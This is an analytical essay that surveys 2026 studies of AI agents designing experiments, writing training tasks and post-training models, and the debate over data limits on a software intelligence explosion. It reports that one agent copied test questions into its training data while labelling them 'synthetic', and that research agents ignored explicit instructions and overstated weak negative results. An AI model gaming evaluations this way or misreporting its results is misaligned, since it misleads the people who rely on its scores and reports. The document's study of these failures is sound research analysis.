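A scientist usually has to choose more than the settings of one experiment. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could plan all the experiments for a machine-learning paper. They took 300 papers from leading conferences and gave each model the problem, the related work and the proposed method. The model had to choose the main experiments, tests of individual components and any further analyses, as well as the datasets, the rival methods to compare against and the measures of success.

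GPT-5.2 graded each of the six parts of a plan out of 5 by comparing it with the work reported in the paper. It was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own plans too. The models averaged 14.81 out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best with 18.62, followed by GPT-5.2 with 18.22, Kimi-K2 with 15.62, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 13.92, Qwen3-Max with 13.05, Gemini 3 Pro with 12.65 and Grok-4 with 12.55.

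The models did worst at choosing datasets, rival methods and measures of success. Claude, for instance, scored 4.62 for its further analyses but only 2.01 for its datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that these practical choices are the main bottleneck. But the scoring may exaggerate the problem, because several datasets may suit the same question, and a model can lose marks for a reasonable choice that the authors didn't make. Nobody ran the plans to see whether they would work.

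Access to web search made no significant difference for five of the seven models, and it lowered GPT-5.2's score from 18.22 to 16.77. GPT-5.2's score rose to 20.47 with a more structured process, in which it chose its datasets and rival methods before planning the experiments. This suggests that some of the weakness came from how the model organised the work, though its choices of datasets and rival methods were still weaker than the rest of its plan.

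### Open-ended research

Grading a plan can't show how a model responds when an experiment fails. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review the results as they would a conference submission. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments, and access to the web.

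The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The choice of experiments was much of the problem. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the original authors, then rejected them after testing them on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially. They presented these weak negative results as important findings.

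A negative result from such a test is little reason to give up on a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis has an even chance of being true. The experiment would detect the predicted effect only three times in ten if it existed, and would falsely report it one time in twenty if it didn't. A negative result then lowers the probability of the hypothesis only from 50 to 42 per cent.

The agents had the resources for better experiments but spent less than half of their model budgets. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of running new experiments. Human reviewers later made many of the same criticisms. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for AI reviews and how long the paper could be,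 so neither paper met the technical requirements for a conference submission.

The study covered only two papers, so it can't show how often agents fail in this way. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and found nearly all the same problems, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them. They also planned to test more papers with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

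People chose the questions in the shadow evaluations, but *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked the reviewers' standards against human decisions. The agent's independence was also limited, because the kind of research it did changed with the one or two sentences that set its research area.

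### What separates the two kinds of problem

Most of the good results come from tasks with a closed set of hypotheses. The chemistry benchmark supplied all 20 mechanisms, and the reward for Twenty Questions depended on a list of possible answers. ARC-AGI-3 is less closed, because nobody tells the player which rules are possible. But its games show the result of every move immediately, and a level ends when the player reaches the goal, so a model can find out within a few moves that its theory is wrong.

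Research often provides no such signal. The agents in the shadow evaluations already had a question, but they had to decide which explanations to consider, what evidence would distinguish them and when to abandon an approach. Models struggle even without the added difficulty of finding a worthwhile question.

Results within AI research also suggest that clear feedback matters. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as improving the training of a small language model. In those tasks a program scores each attempt, so the agent can keep whatever raises the score. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no reliable score to improve, so they had to judge for themselves whether their evidence was good enough.

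The difference could have other causes. Models may be worse at long tasks, and a research project lasts much longer than a game and has more expensive experiments. The models in the shadow evaluations were also older than GPT-6 Astra. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in about six months, so poor results from the summer of 2026 are weak evidence about what models will be able to do a year later.

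A modified version of the chemistry benchmark could help separate these explanations. Kuroki and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can propose new hypotheses or revise its starting list. If the list omitted the true mechanism, the model would have to notice that none of the 20 listed mechanisms was right and propose another. The task would be just as short and cheap as before, so a large drop in performance would point to the open hypothesis space as the cause.

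## How well current agents build their own training data

In most of the tests so far, people set the problem and the agent had to investigate it. An agent that builds training data also has to decide which problems to write, or pick from existing collections, for a model to practise on, and a problem can be clear, correct and relevant without teaching the model anything.

### Problems that a model sometimes solves

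Suppose a model attempts a task many times, and a program marks each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If p is the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that pass, then the variance of the mark is

p(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1, and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. At a pass rate of 10 per cent it is 0.09, and at 1 per cent it is about 0.01.

Methods such as GRPO need this variation because they score each attempt against others at the same task. If all the attempts pass or all fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing. The chance that six attempts include both a pass and a failure is 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶, where p is the chance that a single attempt passes. That is 97 per cent when p is 50 per cent, 47 per cent when p is 10 per cent and 6 per cent when p is 1 per cent.

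In a simple case, the same expression gives the speed of learning. Suppose training adjusts a single number x, and the pass rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope of p with respect to x is then p(1 − p), so the same small increase in x raises the pass rate about 25 times as much when it is 50 per cent as when it is 1 per cent.

This argument covers only what a model learns from its own attempts, since a worked solution can teach it to do something it has never managed. A task can also have a middling pass rate and still be useless. If the answer key were a list of coin tosses, guesses would pass half the time, but the model would have nothing to learn, as with the noisy television. The useful range of difficulty shifts as the model improves, because tasks it used to solve half the time become too easy.

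### Writing one task at a time

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write tasks in this range. It used 24 existing tasks from three collections covering command-line work, scientific computing and office workflows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the target model that the new data should improve, attempted each task six times. For each task, the agent under test read the original and the record of those attempts. It then had 45 minutes to write one new task and a program to check the answer, and it could try out drafts on the target model.

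The score for each new task is

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight serious defects, such as having a checker that accepts wrong answers or being a copy of the original with only the names and numbers changed, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality measures whether the task tests the target model's weak points. Before the agent starts, Claude Opus 5 lists about five decisions in the original task that the target model got wrong or could easily have got wrong. The agent never sees this list. A new task gets full marks for quality if it includes at least 60 per cent of those decisions.

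Each agent wrote two new tasks for each original, 48 in all. A task counted as usable if it passed the gate at the right difficulty.

| Agent | Tasks at the right difficulty (%) | Usable tasks, out of 48 | Average score, out of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 9 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3 | 10 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6 | 7 | 0.139 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7 | 9 | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0 | 5 | 0.097 |

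The agents produced too few usable tasks to be ranked with any confidence, but all five struggled mainly with difficulty, and between 75 and 85 per cent of their tasks were too easy or too hard. Little of this is due to chance, because a task with a true pass rate of 40 per cent would land in the accepted range about nine times in ten. The agents were much better at targeting the model's weak points, with average quality between 0.70 and 0.97 among usable tasks.

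In one success, the original task was to find an urgent email from a customer and post an alert about it, which the target model did in all six attempts. Kimi K3 replaced it with a shift handover, in which the target model had to read a night's worth of alerts and list the critical incidents that no later email had closed. The target model solved that version in two of six attempts.

The failures came largely from too little testing. Luo and colleagues found that all the agents sometimes tested a draft once, made a large change in one direction and delivered the result without retesting it. The agents also added a trap to a task and then, to be fair to the solver, explained it in the instructions, which removed the difficulty. They spent most of their time reading earlier attempts and left testing until the last few minutes.

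When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, though some of the gain may have come from the maximum reasoning effort that Luo and colleagues also set for the longer test. Each usable task cost about the same, $11.88 with the shorter limit and $12.62 with the longer one, not counting the target model's attempts. At that price, 10,000 tasks would cost about $120,000. A developer with enough computing power could therefore get a large dataset from an agent that mostly fails, as long as it can recognise and discard the failures.

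Luo and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude or Gemini model as an author, so the scores don't show what the strongest agents can do. They also didn't train the target model on the new tasks, so it is still an assumption that practising on a task that exposes a weakness will fix that weakness.

### From a dataset to a better model

Other tests measure the model that training produces. They mostly concern *post-training*, the stage that turns a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant.

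*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of data choice. The agents chose the training examples and a few settings, but all used the same training method and 35-billion-parameter base model. Each agent could train and test several versions of the model within 16 hours and $500, then submit one. The four agents were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

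| Benchmark | Base model (%) | Lowest of four agents (%) | Highest of four agents (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12.0 | 33.0 | 46.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 |

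The agent's data raised the model's score in 20 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark and lowered it in the other four. These are single runs, mostly on 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The agents also chose which version to submit using the same questions that produced the final score, which may have inflated their scores.

It is less clear that the agents learned from their results. A later version beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs, which Meng and colleagues count as evidence of useful research, but this is no more than we'd expect if the versions came in random order. With four versions in random order, the best would come after the first three times out of four, and the median run had 4.5 versions. Meng and colleagues also stress that, of the 23 runs that continued past their best version, 18 ended with a worse version and five with an equally good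 one. This isn't strong evidence that the agents misused feedback either, because no version can beat the best one.

Some individual runs are more convincing. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15 per cent for eight versions, then jumped to 55 per cent after changing its data. Other researchers are trying to make such discoveries more systematic. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system, DataMaster, that keeps a tree of different ways to build a dataset and saves evidence from each for later attempts.

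*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent received a small base model, one benchmark to improve on and ten hours with a single GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI models. The agent had to find its own data on the web and choose its own training method. In March 2026, models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent across four base models and seven benchmarks, compared with 7.5 per cent for the base models and 51.1 per cent for the developers' own post-trained versions. The conference abstract gives a later best score of 27.9 per cent.

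Newer agents have closed more of the gap. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 per cent with Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. The base model scored 4.5 per cent and the official version 44.8, so the agent closed 79 per cent of the gap between them. The best agent in March closed 36 per cent, but that figure covers all four base models, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

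Part of this progress may come from teaching the base models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily this way, because base models' answers are often right but wrongly formatted. Showing the base models a few examples, without any training, raised their average from 7.5 to 18.1 per cent. The official versions also have to handle many tasks beyond these seven benchmarks, while each agent could train its model for a single one.

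Being able to choose their own data also let the agents cheat. The rules forbade training on test questions, but an AI judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for contaminated data in 12 of 84 runs. In some of these runs, it had copied test questions into its training data as "synthetic" examples. Training on test questions greatly raises the test score, but the higher score doesn't show whether the agent can find good data. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the base model's score.

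### Four agents and a small model

The strongest result so far comes from *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a longer and much more expensive project. It gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and asked them to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on six tasks covering mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, following instructions and taking several actions in a row. The agents worked for 104 hours and made all the research decisions. They could use public datasets, but couldn't call or download another model to write training examples. The project cost about $12,000, mostly for GPUs.

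The model's average rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the developer's own version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9 for the developer's version. Neither lead is statistically significant, so the two models are best regarded as level. Zhou and colleagues had removed training examples that overlapped with either set of tests, so the kind of cheating seen on PostTrainBench is unlikely to explain the gains.

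The averages hide large differences between skills. The agents' model did better than the official one at taking several actions in a row (95.6 to 81.8) and worse at logic (63.0 to 79.5). It also scored well below the developer's two reasoning models, which got 73.3 and 80.5 on the first set of tests. Still, the agents had built a single model with broad abilities, which is harder than training a separate one for each benchmark.

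One of the agents' best decisions was to change how the model generated data during reinforcement learning. Agent 3 noticed that the model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next word, as it did in most of the tests. During training, the model chose words partly at random and rarely got stuck, so the training data contained few examples of this failure. The agent had the model always choose the most probable word in a quarter of its training attempts. With this change and a new set of problems, the model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other agents soon copied the method.

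The agents were less careful about where their data came from. Within the first hour, all four chose the same main source, a public collection of worked solutions called AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled. It made up 76 to 87 per cent of the public examples in their first training sets. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available public datasets and used 27. None ran a controlled comparison of the main source with an alternative.

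The agents did try to broaden the search later. At hour 36, Agent 3 trained a new model on other data, but it stayed near 55 points while the team's best was near 62, and the agent dropped it. This is weak evidence that the first choice was right, because the main line of models had gone through many more rounds of improvement. In active learning terms, once one source worked, the agents put nearly all their effort into refining what they had rather than exploring other sources.

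They also checked the form of their data much more than its accuracy. Each agent read between 30 and 70 excerpts in the first six hours. They rejected collections with solutions that were too long and dropped 1,093 examples that their scoring program couldn't mark. But they rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One agent thought some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

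The best score passed 60 within the first day, then rose by only about seven points in the next three. In the last two days, no new training data went into the model that the team submitted. The gains came from averaging the weights of the team's models and from *self-distillation*, in which a model trains on its own best answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these methods had little left to combine, because all the models descended from the same choice of data. (They could trace this because Athanor logged every job and the data behind it, which makes such logs a possible resource for monitoring.)

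### Systems that set their own problems

An agent could avoid running out of data by inventing new problems as it improves. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that Luo and colleagues describe, a single model both proposes tasks and solves them. It earns a reward as a solver when an automatic check accepts its answer, and as a proposer when the tasks help it learn. The proposer's reward depends on learning because rewarding it for the solver's failures would lead it to set impossible tasks, while rewarding it for the solver's successes would lead it to set trivial ones.

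In board games, self-play provides a suitable difficulty automatically. A player facing a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, and the copy gets stronger as the player does. AlphaZero could therefore keep learning from its own games. Mathematics and programming have no such opponent, so a system has to judge how difficult each new problem is. The agents in AutoDataBench found this hard.

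DeepSeek-V4-Pro was unusual in that test because it was writing tasks for itself. It put more tasks in the right difficulty range than any other agent, 12 out of 48, but seven of those failed the gate. Luo and colleagues point out that the easiest way to keep a suitable difficulty is to stay close to the original, which risks merely copying it. A self-generated curriculum can have the same problem if the model keeps writing slight variations on problems it can already learn from.

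Athanor measures how quickly gains can level off when a model learns from its own answers. The agents had the model answer each problem four times, kept the shortest correct answer and trained the model on it. The first round raised the average score by 1.0 point, and later rounds changed it by at most 0.2. On the largest logic puzzles the model was almost never right, so it had few correct answers to learn from. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, for example, four attempts would produce a correct answer for only about 8 per cent of problems.

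Better problems might have extended these gains. A system that set its own problems could have started with small puzzles and made them larger as the model improved, keeping the pass rate in the useful range. The agents could generate puzzles, but their training sets leaned towards small ones, and Agent 3 excluded puzzles with more than 16 cells from its reinforcement learning. Their results therefore show the limit of repeatedly training a model on its own answers to a narrow set of problems. A system that keeps inventing harder problems may have a higher limit.

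An early attempt at self-improvement by Meng and colleagues did worse. They had an agent running on Kimi K2.6 choose data to train the same model for software repair. The first version the agent tested solved 8 per cent of the tasks and the best solved 22 per cent, while the original model solved 33 per cent. The best version had barely been trained, because the agent had used a single tiny example to check whether the training process itself was causing the damage. That version should have scored about the same as the original model, so some of the 11-point gap probably came from chance or from differences in how the models were run. The agent failed to improve the model, but the trial is not a reliable measure of how much harm the agent's data did.

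### How much the stronger models contributed

Athanor's agents couldn't consult a stronger model, but much of their data came from one indirectly. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled consists of reasoning that its publisher had collected from a stronger model, a process called *distillation*. A sceptic could say that the agents mainly transferred existing abilities into a smaller model, and that most of the improvement came from the stronger model's answers.

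The size of the gain at each stage supports this objection. Under the slightly different test settings that the agents used during the project, the base model scored 16.1. After training on worked solutions, the best of the earlier models that the submission was built from scored 49.7. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 61.7, merging models raised it to 65.5, and self-distillation with further averaging raised it to 66.1. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from the stage that relied most directly on distilled data.

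Even this may understate how much the stronger model contributed. Reinforcement learning works best on problems that a model already solves sometimes, and the base model solved only 9 per cent of the mathematics problems and 11 per cent of the logic puzzles. The worked solutions probably made the later stages more productive by raising those rates.

On the other hand, access to public data alone was not enough. Zhou and colleagues' starter code, run unchanged, reached only 36.4, about 30 points below the final model. Some of the early gain must also have come from learning the test format, which doesn't require a stronger model's reasoning. The comparison with the official version is fairer than it looks, because the developer says it distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones.

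The objection therefore barely weakens the claim that agents can post-train a small model. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that they could improve the most capable models in the same way, because no stronger model would exist to supply the worked solutions. RSIBench-Data has the same limitation, since Claude Opus 4.8 generated the worked solutions in its main tests, whichever agent chose the data.

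Repeating the Athanor project without any distilled datasets would show how much the agents depended on them. AutoDataBench would be a cheaper way to test whether the same agents could work without such datasets, because a task with a reliable checker doesn't need a worked solution from a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 48 attempts cost about $280, excluding the target model and the judge. If Claude Opus 5.5 scored much higher than the five agents in the original test, a developer would have more reason to expect agents to produce useful data for models as capable as themselves.

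## Whether data would slow a rapid rise in AI capability

Unlike the small model in Athanor, the most capable AI systems have no stronger model to learn from. Some forecasters still expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software, become better researchers as a result, and keep accelerating progress even though computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Sceptics reply that AI would run short of data, because nobody has recorded much of what it would need to learn.

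### What makes a step a bottleneck

Suppose a research group runs its experiments one after another, and each takes ten days, one to choose and nine to run. If an AI system could choose instantly, each experiment would take nine days, and progress would be about 1.11 times as fast. If the system still took a day but chose so well that the group needed half as many experiments, progress would be twice as fast.

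The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the time that a step takes and s is how many times faster it becomes. Choosing takes a tenth of the time here, so even an infinite s gives only 1.11. Running takes nine-tenths, so making it instant would give 10. Running is the bottleneck, because it limits progress no matter how quickly anybody chooses. Choosing well gets round the bottleneck by using it less often, and can be worth a long wait. A system that halved the number of experiments could spend up to eleven days choosing each one before the group lost time overall.

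A shortage of data could slow a rapid rise in AI capability by lengthening every stage in proportion or by adding a fixed delay to each, and only the fixed delay would eventually stop the acceleration. In an example from Forethought, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck makes every stage 50 per cent longer, the stages take 6 months and 1.5 months, and progress still accelerates. If each stage instead needs 3 extra months to collect data from the outside world, however capable the AI is, the stages take 7 months and 4 months, and no later stage can take less than 3. Much of the dispute is about which kind of delay to expect.

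### Whether every skill needs its own practice

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, sets out the sceptics' case in most detail in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He doesn't dispute that AI may automate AI research, but he doubts that superhuman ability in every other field would quickly follow.

Reed's first premise is that AI systems become good at what they have practised. Models have outscored law graduates on the bar exam while being far from able to practise law, and they have lost at tic-tac-toe. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to correct one observed failure. Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimating that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write worked examples and marking schemes.

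This is reasonable but indirect evidence about the models of early 2026. Developers would pay for practice data even if skills transferred fairly well, as long as the extra practice was worth more than it cost. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 a few months later suggests that skills do transfer, since the test games were private, though the model may have practised on similar ones.

Forethought accepts much of this premise for the period before AI can do AI research by itself, and agrees with the sceptics that data could significantly delay the start of an explosion. Developers have plenty of computer code to train AI on but far less data that demonstrates research taste. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, they may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job.

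### Which data are missing

Reed's second premise is that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating, but no public archive of negotiations comparable to its archives of computer code. Training a model on such advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code online is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, current coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to produce, and thinks most other tasks are now in the position coding would have been in.

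Forethought divides data shortages into three types. A shortage of *quantity* means too few examples of a familiar kind, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of *quality* means that the examples show the right skill but not at a high enough level. A shortage of *coverage* means that the data omit a skill. For example, a model's training data may include thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but none of the steps taken to build them. Reed's objection is mainly about coverage.

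Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter during a rapid rise in capability. Its forecasts extrapolate a trend of developers getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments. It expects data coverage to be a smaller problem for AI research than for other work, because AI companies do that research themselves. A company can watch its systems fail at a task, write tests for it, and have the systems think for a long time to produce good demonstrations. Human experts can help until the systems surpass them.

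Reed doubts that being present where the work happens is enough. In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed says that AI research includes skills people learn only through experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Reed uses the chip manufacturer TSMC to illustrate how slow recording would be. Even if every employee wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed says, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt at using them would fail, and such frictions could add several years. The point about research skills is more relevant here than chip production, which is a poor example because a software intelligence explosion by definition doesn't depend on making more chips.

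Neither side has measured how long it would take to fill these gaps. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. But money can't quickly produce more experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several leading developers, told the same outlet that the supply of experts severely limits the work, and that rushing it produces "slop". McIntyre is well placed to know, but he also benefits if buyers think good environments are scarce.

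### Whether better learning algorithms could replace the data

People learn from far less data than AI systems do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

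Evolution may have given people a head start, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold the missing knowledge. It holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Counting everything a child sees would narrow the gap in training data between people and models to perhaps a thousandfold. Patel replies that blind and deaf people, who miss much of this information, are just as intelligent.

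Larger models learn more from each token, but not by enough. The usual formula for a model's prediction error, or loss, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If N grows without limit, the middle term disappears, and D can shrink until the last term makes up the difference. When a developer has divided computing power between N and D in the best way, the middle term is β/α times the last one, so D can shrink by a factor of

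(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. These values give a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10, so enlarging current models can't close a gap of thousands or more. However, the formula describes one family of methods and doesn't rule out a better one.

Forethought expects AI researchers to find a better learning algorithm during a rapid rise in AI capability, since the human brain shows that one is possible. It distinguishes between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it, which can apply more widely. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm trained networks to play both. Engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, but people can also use it to learn physics.

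These cases are evidence that learning algorithms can transfer between fields, but Forethought picked them from the successes, and algorithms that failed to transfer would be less well known. AlphaZero's algorithm also relies on exact rules and a clear winner, which most work lacks.

Reed's third premise is that even an excellent learner can't learn from data that don't exist. That is true, but a new employee also starts with no data about the employer and learns on the job. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would still need real experience, but only about as much as a person does. Reed's better reply is that researchers couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without testing the candidates on a varied set of real problems. Forethought suggests developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, then testing it on very different ones, such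 as World of Warcraft or a government's computer system.

Developers could start that test now. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for experiments to inform the wider dispute, and this would be a useful one. If an algorithm that learned quickly on mathematics and code also quickly learned to use an unfamiliar accounting program, Reed's objection would be much weaker.

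### Whether past progress came from algorithms or data

The evidence so far suggests that better data has contributed more to AI progress than better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge lists only a few algorithmic changes with a large effect in recent years and considers most of them minor compared with better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests this by training small models with every combination of seven public training methods and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Models trained on the 2025 text needed 12.0 times less computing power than models trained on the 2019 text to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 method reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. The benefit of a better method mostly didn't depend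 on which text collection was used, and adding the separate effects of method and text accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

The experiment may exaggerate the importance of data at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, and some methods help only large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) concludes that better data and such methods both matter, but that neither fully explains the numbers.

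Most of the collections were different selections from the same archive of web pages, so much of the gain came from choosing data rather than obtaining more. This weakens the case for a rapid rise in AI capability, since there is a limit to how much developers can improve their selection from a fixed archive. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automated researchers could find such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. This would be self-directed data acquisition, and it would speed up the kind of progress that has mattered most in this experiment.

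OpenAI's models have recently been improving faster at predicting text, but this doesn't show that they need fewer examples, because more computing power, better data and better algorithms could each have contributed. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the models' loss on unseen text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and then benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and several increases in scale.

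Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss also doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. It is therefore little help in deciding whether practice at one skill improves others. A developer could test whether algorithms are becoming more efficient with data by training old and new designs on the same limited text and comparing them.

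### Practising in simulations

Reed's fourth premise is that simulated practice can't replace real practice, partly because a system in a data centre couldn't tell whether it was improving. Even in programming, automated graders can accept work that they should reject. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A system that trains against such a grader may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing good work. The title of Reed's essay refers to this problem, which economists call Goodhart's law.

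The SWE-bench finding is the best-supported figure in Reed's argument, but it shows only that the signal is imperfect. A developer could also use a modest number of the maintainers' decisions to improve the grader. This would be harder for a skill such as winning an election, where there are few real results and each takes years.

Reed adds, more tentatively, that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up what customers will pay for a new product, because many of them won't know until they see it. Reed compares this to planning for a complicated board game and finding the plan useless within minutes, once the other players start to move.

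Forethought's answer is that systems would use simulated tasks to develop a good learning algorithm and then learn the details from real experience, so the simulated customers wouldn't need to be accurate. That is a good answer if the experience comes quickly. But if the goal is to get customers to renew a yearly contract, a system has to wait a year to see whether they do, and better AI doesn't shorten that wait.

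### Getting data from the rest of the economy

Reed concludes that if simulation can't fill the gaps, AI companies will have to get data by putting their systems to work throughout the economy. Forethought agrees that companies will need real-world data after the explosion but expects them to get it quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year.

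Recording could plausibly happen that fast, so the greater uncertainty is whether firms would agree to it. A firm's data may set it apart from its rivals. Forethought expects AI companies to persuade firms by offering enough money, or by promising that a system trained on a firm's data will work only for that firm.

Forethought also gives an example of how such deals could fail. Three sandwich suppliers each make $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would make $9. If only two sold, it would make $5, but the third supplier would control the remaining scarce resource and take $4 of the $5. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would have done better by refusing. The suppliers could therefore fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them. Forethought doesn't know how realistic this is, and nobody has yet been able to observe firms making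 such a choice.

### Learning beyond the human record

Even within AI research, Forethought expects two problems with data to slow the rise in capability. One is that AI will run out of things to learn from people. So far, developers have improved the quality of their data by discarding bad web pages and paying experts for good examples. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, developers can't improve its data this way. It will have to use a great deal of computation to produce work better than any it was trained on, and then learn from that work.

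AI can already do this where checking an answer is easier than finding it. An expert can set a problem that no person can solve and recognise a correct solution when the model finds one, which gives the model something better than human work to learn from. In Athanor, training a small model on its own best answers soon stopped helping, which is a reason for caution, though the agents hadn't given it harder problems as it improved.

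The other problem is that people won't have written about the techniques that AI invents. Current models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. A new design might have only a handful of AI-written papers, too few for a system that needs many examples. An AI system could therefore match human researchers on existing methods and fall behind them again on its own inventions. Forethought calls this setback a "paradigm tax". The system could generate a large and varied set of examples for each new technique, but this would take time and computing power.

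Forethought argues that both problems would lengthen each stage of an explosion by roughly the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. This is the weakest step in its argument, because as AI moves further beyond human level, people will be less able to check its work, and reliable data could keep getting harder to produce.

How much that would matter depends on how much progress would otherwise accelerate. In Forethought's example, the first stage takes four months and the second takes one, so the extra cost would have to quadruple between them to cancel the acceleration. If the second stage took three and a half months, a rise of about 14 per cent would be enough.

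The slowdown could also be smaller than Forethought's main account suggests. If improving data has gradually become harder as data quality approaches that of the best human work, past trends already include some of the slowdown. Progress beyond that level could then be faster than a forecast based on those trends would suggest.

Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the rapid rise in AI capability take more than twice as long. This figure is an informed guess, since Forethought doesn't derive it from a model or a measurement.

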